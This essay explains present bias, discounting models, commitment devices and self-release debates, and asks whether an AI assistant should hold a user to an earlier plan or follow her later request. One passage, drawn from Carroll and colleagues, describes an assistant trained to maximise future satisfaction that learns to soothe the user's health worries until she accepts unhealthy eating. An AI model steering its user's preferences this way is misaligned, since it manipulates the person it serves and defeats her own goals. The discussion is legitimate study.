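# Present bias, multiple selves and precommitment in AI assistance

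## How a plan and a later wish come to conflict

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, beyond any steady discounting of the future. People with present bias may plan to save, exercise or eat well, but prefer to do something else when the time comes. Economists have studied this pattern since the 1950s, along with precommitment, in which people try to counter it by restricting or penalising their own later choices in advance. A user can now tell an AI assistant about a plan and later ask the same assistant to abandon it.

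*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case. Alice, a user with health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. This second instruction is an override request, meaning a later instruction to set aside a plan that the user had asked the assistant to uphold. Both instructions come from Alice, and the assistant cannot follow both.

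Whether Alice's plan or her later wish should govern may depend on why her wish changed, though she could type the same words whatever the reason. She may be tired and hungry and may regret the meal by morning. That would be a lapse, an override request that comes from temptation or clouded judgement. Or her doctor may have told her that the diet is unnecessary, or she may have decided after some thought that she would rather enjoy her food. Either would be a change of mind, which rests on new information or changed values and which she will stand by.

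A lapse is harder to explain than a change of mind, because Alice's health, her tastes and the menu may all be just as she expected when she made the plan. The theory of discounting explains how her preference can still reverse.

### Steady discounting

Discounting a future benefit means giving it less weight than the same benefit would have now. The standard economic model uses exponential discounting, in which each further day of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by the same factor, δ (delta), usually a little below 1. A benefit of size A that arrives in D days is worth A × δ^D today.

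Someone who discounts in this way may be very impatient but will never reverse a plan just because time has passed. Suppose the choice is between 100 on day 10 and 150 on day 12. The rewards are always two days apart, so the comparison is always between 100 and 150 × δ². If δ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 1.215 times as much as the sooner one, whether the person compares them on day 0 or day 10.

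*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956), the paper that founded the economic literature on the subject, showed that people who are free to reconsider a plan will in general keep to it only if they discount at a constant rate. This is true even if everything they expected about the future turns out to be right. To keep to a plan made in 1956 for dividing spending between 1957 and 1958, a person must still give those two years the same relative weight when 1957 arrives. Constant discounting guarantees this, but with any other discount function that depends on distance from the present, the relative weights shift as the dates come closer.

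The conflict arises only when a person gives a pleasure extra weight because it is near, rather than because of its date. In Strotz's example, a person may value champagne on September 26 highly because that day is a birthday. This reason is as strong in March as in September, so it causes no conflict. Likewise, if Alice wants cake on her birthday, and would have said so when she set up the diet, her wish is not due to present bias.

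### Hyperbolic discounting and the reversal

Psychologists who experimented with animals in the 1960s proposed a different curve, and later researchers extended it to people. Hyperbolic discounting falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. A common version, which O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, give in their review of the field, makes the present value V of a reward

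V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 1 per day, the same pair of rewards looks quite different as the days go by.

| Seen from | 100 on day 10, hyperbolic | 150 on day 12, hyperbolic | 100 on day 10, steady (δ = 0.9) | 150 on day 12, steady (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 34.9 | 42.4 |
| Day 7 | 25 | 25 | 72.9 | 88.6 |
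| Day 10 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 121.5 |

On day 0 the hyperbolic discounter prefers to wait for the 150. On day 7 the two rewards are worth the same to them. After that the smaller one is worth more, and by day 10 it is worth twice as much as the larger. From ten days away, waiting two more days raises the discount formula's denominator from 11 to 13, which makes little difference. When the smaller reward is at hand, the same two days raise it from 1 to 3. The preference changes only because the rewards are closer, since the person has learned nothing new and likes them as much as before.

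### The beta-delta model

Economists mostly use a simpler formula. In the beta-delta model, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, everything later than now is multiplied by an extra factor β (beta) below 1, on top of the steady factor δ. If u₀ is the satisfaction a person gets today, u₁ tomorrow's and so on, the total value of a plan today is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

When β equals 1 the extra factor disappears and steady discounting returns.

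*Intertemporal Choice Theory* (2018), a lecture by the Harvard economist David Laibson, gives the example of an exercise session that takes 6 units of effort on the day and brings 8 units of benefit the day after. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the person plans to go when asked the day before, because effort and benefit both lie in the future and β halves both, which makes the session worth 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1. On the day itself, the effort is immediate and counts in full, while β still halves the benefit, so the session is worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2. The person stays at home and plans to exercise tomorrow instead.

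The reversal can also happen when β is above 0.5. With δ = 1, a person will plan a session and then skip it whenever the effort it takes is less than its benefit but more than β times its benefit. If the benefit is 8 and β is 0.5, this happens for any session that takes between 4 and 8 units of effort. The person will go through with a session that takes 3 units despite the bias, and would not plan one that takes 9.

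Alice's case has the opposite timing, with the pleasure first and the harm afterwards. Laibson's lecture gives the example of free candy that brings 2 units of pleasure at once and 3 units of harm later. The day before, the candy is worth 0.5 × (2 − 3) = −0.5, so the person plans not to eat it. At the moment of eating, it is worth 2 − 0.5 × 3 = +0.5. Laibson also cites an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which large majorities chose a healthy snack to eat the following week but an unhealthy one to eat straight away.

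Discounting the future at a steady rate cannot explain noticeable impatience over a single day. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider someone who cares 1 per cent less about tomorrow than about today. If the same rate applied to each later day, a year's delay would reduce a benefit to 0.026 of its value, and nobody cares forty times more about today than about the same day next year.

The hyperbolic curve and the beta-delta formula predict the reversal at different times. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the rewards of 100 and 150 are valued at 50 and 75 on every day up to day 9, then at 100 and 75 on day 10, so the preference reverses only on day 10. O'Donoghue and Rabin think the beta-delta formula is closer to the psychology because, in their view, most of the departure from steady discounting is a bias towards now. They concede that few studies have compared the two forms directly. If they are right,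 an assistant should expect override requests to cluster at the moment of acting rather than in the days before.

### Where the theory came from

Phelps and Pollak first used the beta-delta formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about later ones. Separately, the psychologist George Ainslie and others gathered evidence that animals and people discount roughly hyperbolically. Laibson combined the two in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applying the formula to conflict within one person. He modelled the person as a series of "temporal selves", each in control for one period and playing a kind of game against the later ones. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) worked out how much people's behaviour depends on whether they foresee their own bias.

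Talk of multiple selves goes back to Strotz, who wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". Economists use it mainly as a modelling convenience. The earlier self is the person when planning, and the later self is the same person when acting. Philosophers dispute whether they are more than that.

### Naive and sophisticated users

Naive and sophisticated users can have the same β, but only sophisticated users foresee their own present bias, and they may act against it in advance. On the evening before the exercise session, both value it at +1. The naive user expects to go and, in Laibson's version, joins a gym and never exercises. The sophisticated user predicts that the session will feel like −2 tomorrow, so they expect to stay at home and do not buy a membership.

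*Sophisticated present bias*, a chapter of Jason Collins's online text on behavioural economics, uses a library fine to show how foresight can save a borrower money. The example again sets β at 0.5 and δ at 1. The borrower can pay $10 today, $15 next week or $25 the week after. To a naive borrower, $15 next week feels like $7.50 now, so they wait. A week later, the $25 feels like $12.50, which is less than the $15 then due, so they wait again and end up paying $25. A sophisticated borrower foresees the second delay and compares $10 now with $25 in two weeks. The $25 feels like $12.50, so they pay the $10.

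Foresight does not always help, though. Collins's other example offers a passable film today worth 6, a good one next week worth 10, or a great one in two weeks worth 16. The naive viewer plans to wait for the great film but gives in next week and sees the good one. The sophisticated viewer knows this will happen and rules out the great film. Today, the good film feels worth only 5, against 6 for the passable one, so the sophisticated viewer sees the passable film, the worst of the three. Rabin and O'Donoghue found more generally that sophistication reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks but makes people more inclined to take pleasures too early.

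The sophisticated viewer has no way to rule out next week's film. From today's point of view, the great film is worth 8 and the passable one 6, so a device that held the viewer to the great film would be worth having, even if the viewer had to give up a little to get it.

Most people are probably somewhere in between, knowing they have a problem but underestimating it. Such a user might ask an assistant for help but choose a restraint that is too weak, while a fully naive user would see no reason to ask. Alice did ask, which suggests that she expected temptation. But O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against treating every apparent commitment as proof that someone foresaw their present bias. Someone who buys snacks in small packets may be guarding against overeating, or may wrongly believe each time that a small packet will be enough.

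### Commitment devices

Strotz described two options for people who know they will not follow their plans. They can choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out, as the borrower did with the fine. Or they can precommit, by removing the later choice or arranging a penalty for it. Strotz's everyday examples included Christmas clubs, which were savings schemes that people joined despite poor returns, and Strotz's own decision to take a nine-month salary in twelve instalments and forgo the interest. The paper opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up.

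People precommit by using commitment devices. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines these as arrangements that make some of a person's later choices harder, more expensive or even impossible, and whose main purpose is to help that person carry out a plan they might otherwise fail to keep. Because the definition depends on purpose, someone who takes out a loan for the cash is not precommitting, even though the loan forces them to make regular payments. Neither is someone who buys a plane ticket early because it is cheaper. An assistant that sees only a purchase or a calendar entry therefore cannot tell whether its user meant to be bound.

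Commitment devices range from hard to soft. A hard device removes options or takes money, such as a savings account whose holder forfeits interest after missing a monthly deposit. A soft device only adds friction or a reminder. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a separate savings account labeled "Hawaiian Vacation", which the holder can empty at any time with no penalty except some discomfort. An assistant could offer Alice a soft device by reminding her of the diet and asking her to wait ten minutes before it places the order, or a hard one by refusing outright, as she originally requested. How hard the refusal is depends on her other options. If she can order from another app in thirty seconds, it adds little more than friction.

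A commitment device can work as intended and still leave its user worse off. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract before a ten-mile training run, agreeing to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any of it. Whether the contract is good for her depends on whether she has better information before the run or during it. She may see the benefits of training more clearly before she starts, but during the run she knows how much it hurts, and people tend to forget pain. This question cannot arise in the exercise example, which assumes that the effort of exercising is 6 on both days. It can arise with real users, and their choices alone do not show when they are better informed.

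### How strong present bias is

How often this matters depends on the size of β. Estimates of β depend heavily on what researchers ask people to choose between.

Most experiments have used money, offering for example a smaller sum today or a larger one next month. Money is convenient but awkward to use, because present bias concerns when people enjoy or suffer something, not when they are paid. Someone who receives $20 today need not spend it today, and someone with savings or credit can spend before a payment arrives. O'Donoghue and Rabin go as far as to say that choices over dated payments are no evidence of time preference unless people are short of cash. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger asked the same people to make choices about when to receive money and when to do tedious work. They found very little present bias in the choices about money and considerably more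 in the choices about work.

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) pooled 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In each study, participants divided a reward between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates. People were present-biased on average, but many studies could not rule out a β of 1. The estimates varied widely, mainly depending on whether the reward was money. There were also signs that researchers had modestly over-reported results in favour of present bias.

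Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, cast a wider net and put β at 0.82 for money, or 0.87 after a correction for selective reporting, and at 0.66 for other rewards. Their newer analysis has moved both figures closer to 1. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, draw on 86 studies and arrive at these averages:

| Type of reward | Average β | 95% confidence interval |
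|---|---|---|
| Money, corrected for selective reporting | 0.938 | 0.905 to 0.972 |
| Non-monetary rewards | 0.750 | 0.643 to 0.857 |

Present bias is stronger for real effort than for money, and stronger still for other non-monetary rewards such as consumption. The non-monetary average, which includes effort, is more relevant to diets and exercise than the monetary average. It is also less certain, because only 13 of the 81 estimates in the 2021 dataset concerned anything but money.

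The exercise example uses a β of 0.5 for easy arithmetic, but by these estimates that is a stronger bias than the average person seems to have. At 0.75, a session that takes 6 units of effort and brings 8 units of later benefit is worth zero on the day, so the average person would be undecided about going. At 0.938 it is worth +1.5 and the person goes. An assistant that assumed every override request came from present bias would therefore often be wrong. The bias changes the decision mainly when the plan was only moderately attractive to begin with, and for people whose β is well below average.

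### What an assistant adds

An alarm clock is a very soft commitment device, because the sleeper who sets it in the evening can switch it off when it rings in the morning. Nobody asks whether the clock should have followed the evening plan or the morning wish, because it can only ring and stop.

An AI assistant can do much more than an alarm clock. It can store Alice's plan and her reasons for it, and it receives her later request in words, often with an explanation. If she doesn't give one, it can ask. It also carries out her choice. When it orders the meal, it takes part in what she does, as a clock does not when she sleeps late, and when it declines or delays the order, it is the one restraining her. The assistant's designer has to decide how it will respond when she asks to override her plan, and having it obey the latest instruction by default is also a decision.

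The assistant can also influence what Alice wants. In a second version of the story, Carroll and colleagues suppose that its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, she settles into eating unhealthily without guilt, and in the end she is truly satisfied. The Alice who first asked for help might have been horrified. Her later contentment does not show that the assistant was right to drop the plan, because the assistant helped cause it.

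## The case for following the current request

The simplest rule for the assistant is to do what Alice asks now. It may remind her of the diet and ask whether she is sure, but if she says yes, it places the order.

### The user who is present

The assistant can consult only the Alice who wants fast food. It cannot ask the Alice who made the plan whether she meant to include birthdays, or nights when every other kitchen is closed, so it has to guess from what she wrote. If it refuses, the later Alice goes without the meal and has to argue with software, whereas the earlier Alice gave up nothing by writing the instruction. Tomorrow's Alice may be glad it refused, but the assistant cannot consult her either.

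People usually want their later preferences to decide. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1982) observed that someone who books a ski holiday eight months ahead tries to predict what they will want then, and means that later preference to count. A plan to frustrate a later preference is an exception, and Schelling was wary of assuming that the planner is a fair judge of it. He thought that the person who sets the alarm does fully appreciate how unpleasant it will be to get up, but admitted that he was not in bed when he gave that answer. He added that "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented" because people write about self-control while they are awake.

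Cowen (1991) argues in *Self-Constraint Versus Self-Liberation* that we should not presume in favour of the side of a person that makes rules, since it and the impulsive side can each disregard the other's interests. The earlier self is also not always the calmer one. Cowen cites Robert Merton's study of wartime radio appeals, in which some listeners telephoned at once to pledge money for war bonds because they wanted to commit themselves before having second thoughts. An assistant that always sided with the earlier self would hold people to such pledges.

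### Releasing the assistant from its promise

When the assistant agreed to refuse Alice's future requests, it made her something like a promise. The person who receives a promise can normally release the one who made it. If a friend has promised to drive Alice to the airport and she tells them not to bother, the friend no longer has to. By the same rule, Alice's override request releases the assistant.

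Her case is unusual because she asked the assistant to keep its promise even if she later tried to release it. Schelling asked whether someone who has made such a promise must keep it, or even may keep it. The law mostly favors the person's later wishes. For example, people cannot commit themselves to a weight-loss clinic that will hold them after they change their minds (review of Schelling, Partisan Review, 1984).

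Someone might answer that Alice is not free to release the assistant, because she owes it to herself to keep to her plan. The philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that nobody can owe themselves anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* gives Singer's argument in three premises:

1. Anyone who is owed a duty has a right against the person who owes it.
2. Whoever holds such a right can give it up, which frees the other person from the duty.
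3. People cannot free themselves from their own duties.

Suppose Alice promises herself to keep to the diet, and so has a duty to herself. By the first premise, she has a right against herself. By the second, she can give up that right and release herself from the duty. But by the third, nobody can release themselves from a duty, because a duty that people can drop whenever they like does not bind them. So Alice never had the duty. Philosophers call this the paradox of self-release. Thomas Hobbes similarly argued that a sovereign is not subject to the law because he can repeal any law.

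Singer concluded that a promise to oneself is only a firm resolution. *Paradoxical Obligations* (de Leeuw, 2025) describes a person who gives up junk food on New Year's Day and tires of the effort by July. On Singer's view, this person has dropped a resolution and wronged nobody.

#### Replies to the paradox

Several philosophers have since defended duties to oneself, but most of their replies do little for an earlier self against a later one.

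G. A. Cohen and Connie Rosati reject the third premise. Cohen argues that a law binds the sovereign who made it until the sovereign repeals it, and Rosati says much the same of promises to oneself. De Leeuw cites Kyle Fruh's comparison with someone in a locked room who has the key but cannot leave until they use it. On this account, Alice has a duty to keep to her diet until she decides to release herself. Daniel Muñoz thinks release takes even less, because merely choosing to do what such a duty forbids is enough to waive it.

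Followers of Kant more often hold that people cannot release themselves from some duties to themselves. Alice might have a duty to look after her health because she matters, and she could not cancel it because she cannot stop mattering. This duty may count against the fast food, but it would do so even if she had never made a plan, and it would not support a plan that was bad for her.

Paul Schofield argues that people have duties to themselves across time. On his view, a young smoker wrongs the older person who will have lung cancer, and cannot waive that person's claim because the smoker does not yet see things from the older person's position. This gives tomorrow's Alice a claim against tonight's Alice. But Schofield also thinks people owe it to themselves not to hamstring their future choices, as Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman does when he ties up his future wealth, and this counts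 against binding.

Schofield's theory also allows for duties to a past self, which is closer to what a defender of Alice's plan needs. Schaab objects in *Binding Oneself* that a person under such a duty could not be released from it, because the past self would have had to waive it before anyone was under it. Schaab also objects that if duties to one's other selves were as strict as duties to other people, they would forbid reasonable trade-offs, such as having a painful operation next month to prevent much more pain later.

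Yuliya Kanygina's view gives the plan more support because it makes it harder for people to release themselves from duties to themselves. Kanygina holds that they do so only if they choose autonomously, in line with their deeper commitments. Her example is Linda, a diabetic who craves cake, knows the risks and asks herself what harm a piece or two could do. Linda's later guilt seems appropriate, which suggests that she did not release herself. Schaab's own theory ties each duty to a role. Someone who owes it to themselves as a philosopher to finish a paper cannot cancel that duty because they want to play video games, since as a philosopher they have no such wish.

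If Kanygina or Schaab is right, a tired Alice may fail to release herself from her diet. The plan would then prevail because her later choice was defective, not because the plan came first. In an earlier paper, Schaab describes someone who promises themselves that they will save for a laptop and then gets a pay rise that covers the cost. This person can release themselves from the promise without difficulty.

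Even if Alice's release fails and she breaks a duty to herself, it does not follow that the assistant or anyone else may make her keep it. Schofield and Anita Allen use duties to oneself to defend some paternalistic laws, but that defense needs a further argument. The better objection to the argument from release is that consent between two people counts only when it is informed, voluntary and competent. The same should be true when Alice releases the assistant, so a request she makes when barely conscious may not release it.

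### What the later self has learned

The later self can see what the day is like, which the planner had to guess. Alice now knows how hungry she is, what else is in the house, how the diet has gone so far and what her doctor said last week. People also learn about the plan itself. Schelling notes that people who could bind themselves to daily exercise or piano practice might find it boring and regret the commitment. Some attempts to quit smoking are so likely to fail that giving in may be better than a long, fruitless struggle.

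Cowen adds that binding oneself generally costs more as the future becomes less certain, because the flexibility it removes is worth more. David Laibson's example of free candy, which brings 2 units of pleasure now and 3 units of harm later, can show how much this matters. Suppose there is a probability p that by the time the candy appears, the person will have learned that it does them no harm. A planner who expects to eat it whenever they are free to do so can compare two arrangements:

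- If the planner arranges a firm refusal, they get 0 whatever happens.
- If they stay free, they get +2 with probability p and −1 otherwise, or 3p − 1 on average.

Staying free is better whenever p is above one third. Present bias does not affect this comparison, because the planner makes it in advance and discounts the pleasure and the harm equally. So even someone who is certain to give in to temptation can be better off without a refusal, if the reasons for the plan are likely enough to disappear.

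When p is low, the same calculation favours the refusal. In a pure case of present bias, the later self has learned nothing and only the timing has changed. A later self can even lose sight of what the planner knew. Schelling describes the person who will not get out of bed as someone who cannot properly picture the consequences of staying there. The argument from later knowledge is therefore strong for plans that run for months in changing circumstances, but weak for a plan made in the afternoon about the same evening.

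### Sugden's opportunity criterion

The economist Robert Sugden defends freedom to choose at each moment without assuming that people know best. Economists usually judge what is good for people by their considered preferences, which are consistent with one another and stable under experience and reflection. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, Sugden (2005) doubts that people always have such preferences. In experiments, people who face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes change their answer about a quarter of the time. Sugden proposes judging instead by people's opportunity to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on each time they face a choice, whether or not those preferences are consistent over time.

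In Sugden's example, Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. In the next period he can sell it back for £9. When Joe is unhappy, he likes risk and thinks the ticket is worth more than £11. When he is happy, he dislikes risk and thinks it is worth less than £9. His mood in each period is random. If he is unhappy first and happy afterwards, he buys the ticket, sells it back and loses £2.

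One might try to protect Joe by stopping him from selling or from buying. The table gives the value of each arrangement to each of his selves, in units of expected satisfaction, when he is unhappy in the first period.

| Joe's freedom | Value to unhappy Joe | Value to happy Joe |
|---|---|---|
| He may buy, and may then sell | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| He may buy, but not sell | 2 | −2 |
| He may not buy | 0 | 0 |

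Each of Joe's selves does best when the other is restrained, and no weighted average of the two ranks full freedom first. Sugden nevertheless thinks Joe can reasonably value full freedom most. In Sugden's account, the continuing Joe is whoever acts at each moment. He bought when he wanted to buy, later sold when he wanted to sell, and need not disown either choice.

Sugden makes this precise with a rule for ranking sets of options. One outcome dominates another if the person would rank it at least as high under every preference they might have. A set of options R dominates a set S if, for every outcome in S, some outcome in R dominates it. Once Joe has the ticket, being free to hold or sell dominates having to hold. The reverse is not true, because a happy Joe would rather sell. Sugden applies the same rule to the first period, comparing the sets of later options that each choice leads to.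 Being free to buy and then sell ranks above being free only to buy, which ranks above not being free to buy. Sugden (2007), in *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable*, concludes generally that the freedom to make a series of individually reasonable choices has positive value even when the series ends in a clear loss.

Applied to Alice, the criterion favours letting her start a diet and letting her drop it. More oddly, it gives zero value to a chance to restrict one's own later choices. For example, suppose Joe could choose in advance which of the three arrangements to live under. Full freedom dominates the other two, so he gains nothing from being able to choose them. Yet Alice originally asked for a way to restrict her later choices, and she evidently thought it was worth something.

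Sugden accepts that this is a problem. The 2005 paper sets aside cases in which people disavow a preference in advance, such as a drinker who supports laws against making serious decisions while drunk. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a reply to the economist Christian Schubert, Sugden describes a person's acceptance of their future preferences as delegating decisions to their future self. But he concedes that some people want outside constraints, for example against addictive products, and that the criterion may need amending for them, though he maintains that such cases are exceptional.

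They may be exceptional among purchases in general, but they are the whole problem for an assistant whose user has asked to be refused. Sugden also designed the criterion for public policy, not private arrangements. He expects a free market to sell people both constraints and ways to escape them, so a company could offer Alice an assistant that refuses her. The criterion supports obedience more strongly when users merely waver and have never asked anyone to hold them to a plan.

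### Practical advantages

An assistant that follows the latest instruction is easy to predict. Alice knows it will do what she says, and she doesn't have to remember all the rules she has given it or wonder how it will interpret them. It doesn't need to monitor her sleep, drinking or mood to decide whether her request counts. Such monitoring would be intrusive, and the assistant might still misjudge her state.

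Following the current request also avoids some dangerous refusals. If Alice takes insulin and her blood sugar drops, she may need sugar at once and be too confused to explain why. An assistant that had agreed to refuse her sweets could mistake this for a craving it was meant to refuse. Its designers could write an exception for emergencies, but they would have to think of each kind in advance, and the assistant would have to recognise it.

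The drawback of following the current request is that the assistant can offer only soft commitment devices, such as reminders and short delays. A user who wants a hard one has to find it elsewhere, perhaps in a savings account with early withdrawal penalties or a friend who will keep the car keys.

### The request that Alice foresaw

The main objection is that Alice expected this request and asked that it not be decisive. If the assistant obeys her now, it overrides the instruction she gave for this situation. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, uses Odysseus and the Sirens to make a similar argument that refusing a change protects a person's agency if the person who will ask for it is "predictably captured" by their surroundings. Schelling gives the everyday example of a man who asks his friends before a party to stop him from driving home drunk. The friends usually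 feel that their obligation is to the sober man who asked for help, and to whom they will have to explain themselves the next day.

The best reply is that Alice's later request withdraws both of her earlier instructions, which were to refuse her unhealthy food and to ignore her if she changed her instructions. She could give the second instruction because her diet was hers to manage, and it still is. Anyone who treats that instruction as final has to show that she had more authority over her diet then than she has now. Speaking first does not give her more authority, as Merton's radio listeners show. Foreseeing the request does not either. *Architectural Wisdom* allows refusal only where the capture is foreseeable, and Alice may have predicted that she would ask without predicting that temptation would be the reason.

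This reply is weaker when the user foresaw both the request and the reason for it. The man at the party said that he would get drunk and ask for his keys, and few people would hand them over when he did. A defender of obedience can allow for this case by arguing that the drunk man is no longer competent to release his friends from their promise. But an assistant that makes the same exception has to judge the user's state, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

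### The doctor and the midnight order

Suppose first that a doctor has told Alice the diet is unnecessary. The assistant should then place the order, because this news removes her reason for the plan. She can release the assistant from the plan under any account that allows self-release, including Kanygina's demanding one. Refusing would not serve even the Alice who made the plan, since she wanted to diet only for her health.

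Suppose nothing has changed except that it is midnight and Alice is tired. She is still the only person the assistant can consult, and she will still be the one who goes hungry. But she knows little that she could not have predicted, except exactly how hungry she feels. Her release counts on Rosati's account but perhaps not on Kanygina's. Sugden's criterion is least secure here, because Alice disavowed this preference in advance. The case for following her current request therefore rests mostly on the practical argument for obedience and the claim that her dinner is hers to decide.

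The assistant gives Alice the same answer in both cases, so it doesn't have to tell them apart. If she makes a midnight request twice a year, obeying her results in two bad dinners. If she makes one most nights, she will hardly have a diet, and she will have gained very little by asking the assistant for help.

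## The case for holding users to their earlier plans

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus (Ulysses to the Romans) orders his crew to untie him, and they refuse because he had earlier told them to. The goddess Circe had warned him that his ship would pass the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. She advised him to plug his crew's ears with wax. If he wanted to hear the song himself, they should tie him to the mast and add more ropes if he begged to be freed. Thomas Schelling quotes this passage at the head of *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), an essay he wrote two years before his lecture on the same subject.

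In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) writes that he often discusses with graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The story gives them better evidence than which order came first, which would not be enough on its own. Ulysses told them what he would ask for and what would make him ask. The song does not make the island safer, so he has no new reason to land there. Landing would kill him, while the ropes only hold him until the ship is out of earshot.

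An AI assistant will rarely have such a clear case. Alice's diet has no end date, one burger will do her little harm, and she might have a good reason for ordering it. An argument for holding her to the diet must also work for ordinary plans like this one.

### Binding oneself as a use of freedom

The social theorist Jon Elster used Odysseus as his model of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), he observes that people normally prefer more options to fewer, but may still restrict their own choices to protect themselves against passion, a change in their preferences, or inconsistency over time. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, or avoid finding out that it exists.

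Under Elster's definition, which Verbeek (2007) gives in *Rational Self-Commitment*, an act counts as precommitment only if it removes later options and is easier than making the right choice later without it. Alice's instruction fits this definition, because typing it in the afternoon is easier than turning down fast food at midnight. But the only option it removes is ordering through the assistant.

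People who bind themselves give up some freedom, but Schelling argued in his lecture that full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself. The law already lets people bind themselves through promises to others. Few people would lend to a borrower whose debts no court would enforce. Schelling quotes the legal scholar Charles Fried, who argued that when people can commit themselves, others can count on them, and more ambitious projects become possible. Much the same is true within one life. If Alice cannot count on what she will do next month, she cannot sensibly start anything that depends on it.

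However, a legally binding promise needs someone else to receive it. Schelling notes that a person who wants discipline can join the army, which can hold them to their enlistment because it has its own interest in the contract. But nobody else has a reason to enforce a person's vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast. Schelling saw this as a gap in the law, though he wanted only cautious experiments to fill it. He thought that giving up one's future freedom was least dangerous when the government was not the enforcer. An AI assistant could fill part of the gap, since it can receive Alice's vow, is available every morning and can usually do no more than decline to help.

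This argument shows that Alice loses something if nobody may hold her to a plan. Respecting her autonomy, her authority to run her own life, therefore cannot simply mean doing whatever she asks now. But she also runs her own life when she chooses tonight's dinner, and the argument does not settle whether her freedom to commit to a plan or her freedom to choose now should give way.

### Why the helper cannot stay neutral

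Schelling's lecture suggests that the assistant cannot stay out of Alice's quarrel with herself, so a designer cannot avoid the question that way. Schelling describes a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*, in which Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale and the ship's blacksmith comes to sear the stump with a red-hot iron. Three sailors hold Ahab down while he begs them to stop, though he understands what will happen if they leave the wound untreated. They ignore him, and later in the film he shows no sign of resenting it.

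Schelling first thought this was an easy case, because he would thank anyone who did the same for him. Then he noticed that he was making a brave decision while facing no pain, and that thanking the sailors afterwards would not prove them right. He could find no way to tell whether an hour of extreme pain was worse than death. He concluded that he was simply taking sides with the Ahab who wanted to live. A sailor who let go would also be taking sides, by favoring the frightened Ahab over the one who would have recovered.

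The 2020 AI Futures blog post *Voice Assistants Become Choice Assistants?* describes a user who decides on a Saturday to stop watching series late on weeknights, but on Tuesday wants another episode. One assistant might treat the user's past choices as their real preferences and start the next episode before they ask. Another might set up the choice so that the user is more likely to go to bed. Neither is neutral, and an assistant that waits for a request and then obeys it is less one-sided but still lets the user's wish on Tuesday override the decision they made on Saturday.

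Alice has more reason to complain if the assistant agreed to refuse her and then gives way, because she relied on that agreement and lost the chance to arrange something else. If it had said at the start that it would never refuse her, she could have asked a friend for help instead. Odysseus would have had the same complaint against a crew that promised to ignore him and then untied him, since he could have put wax in his own ears.

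Keeping the promise also requires less of the assistant than it did of the sailors, who had to tie Odysseus up and hold Ahab down by force. The assistant only has to decline to place an order, and Alice can still place it herself.

If the assistant has to take a side, it needs a reason to choose the planner's. Schelling reports Elster's suggestion that typically only one of a person's selves plans ahead and tries to restrict the other, which thinks only about the present episode. Elster proposed using this difference to decide which self is authentic. This test would favour the Alice who set up the diet.

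An experience from Schelling's childhood, which he describes in the 1980 essay, casts doubt on the test. After seeing a film about Antarctica, he resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. Each evening a warm boy made that decision, and in the night a cold boy woke, cursed him and planned to put the blanket back the next day. But by bedtime the warm boy was in charge again, so the cold boy's plan was never carried out. Both boys could plan, so the ability to plan may show only which self is in charge at a convenient hour. Schelling came to think that both selves can be authentic, in which case the helper has to deal fairly with two opposing needs.

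### Why plans have authority

A plan can deserve respect even if the self who made it is no more authentic than the self who wants to drop it. Verbeek uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning to explain why. His example is a modern Ulysses who walks home from work past a bar called the Sirens. Ulysses would rather go home to Penelope, dinner and a good night's sleep, but he expects to prefer joining his friends when they call him over. So he decides in advance to wave and walk on.

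If only his preference when he is standing outside the bar matters, the earlier decision makes no difference and he should go in. Elster would advise him to take another route home so that he does not face the choice. The philosopher Scott Shapiro argues that a genuine decision is enough to remove the option of going in. Verbeek objects that this would make weakness of will very easy to cure, since anyone who really decided to go home would then go home. But people do break their decisions, and others criticise them for it. That criticism makes sense only if the decision gave them a reason to act on it.

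Bratman's explanation is that people cannot decide everything on the spot, because they are short of time and information and make mistakes in reasoning. So they settle the main points early and leave the details for later. Someone who plans to attend a conference can book the train next week and decide what to wear on the day. But this works only if they treat the main decision as settled, since a decision they reopened every morning would hardly be a plan. They rule out a faculty meeting scheduled for the same time, and they do not reconsider the conference unless they learn something new.

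On this account, Ulysses's plan gives him a new reason to walk past the bar. He weighed the evening's attractions when he had time to think, and he has learned nothing important since. Verbeek adds that Ulysses has a reason to decide early because he doubts he will judge well when his friends are calling. He might be wrong, since an evening at the bar might be better for him, but he has to decide on the evidence he has.

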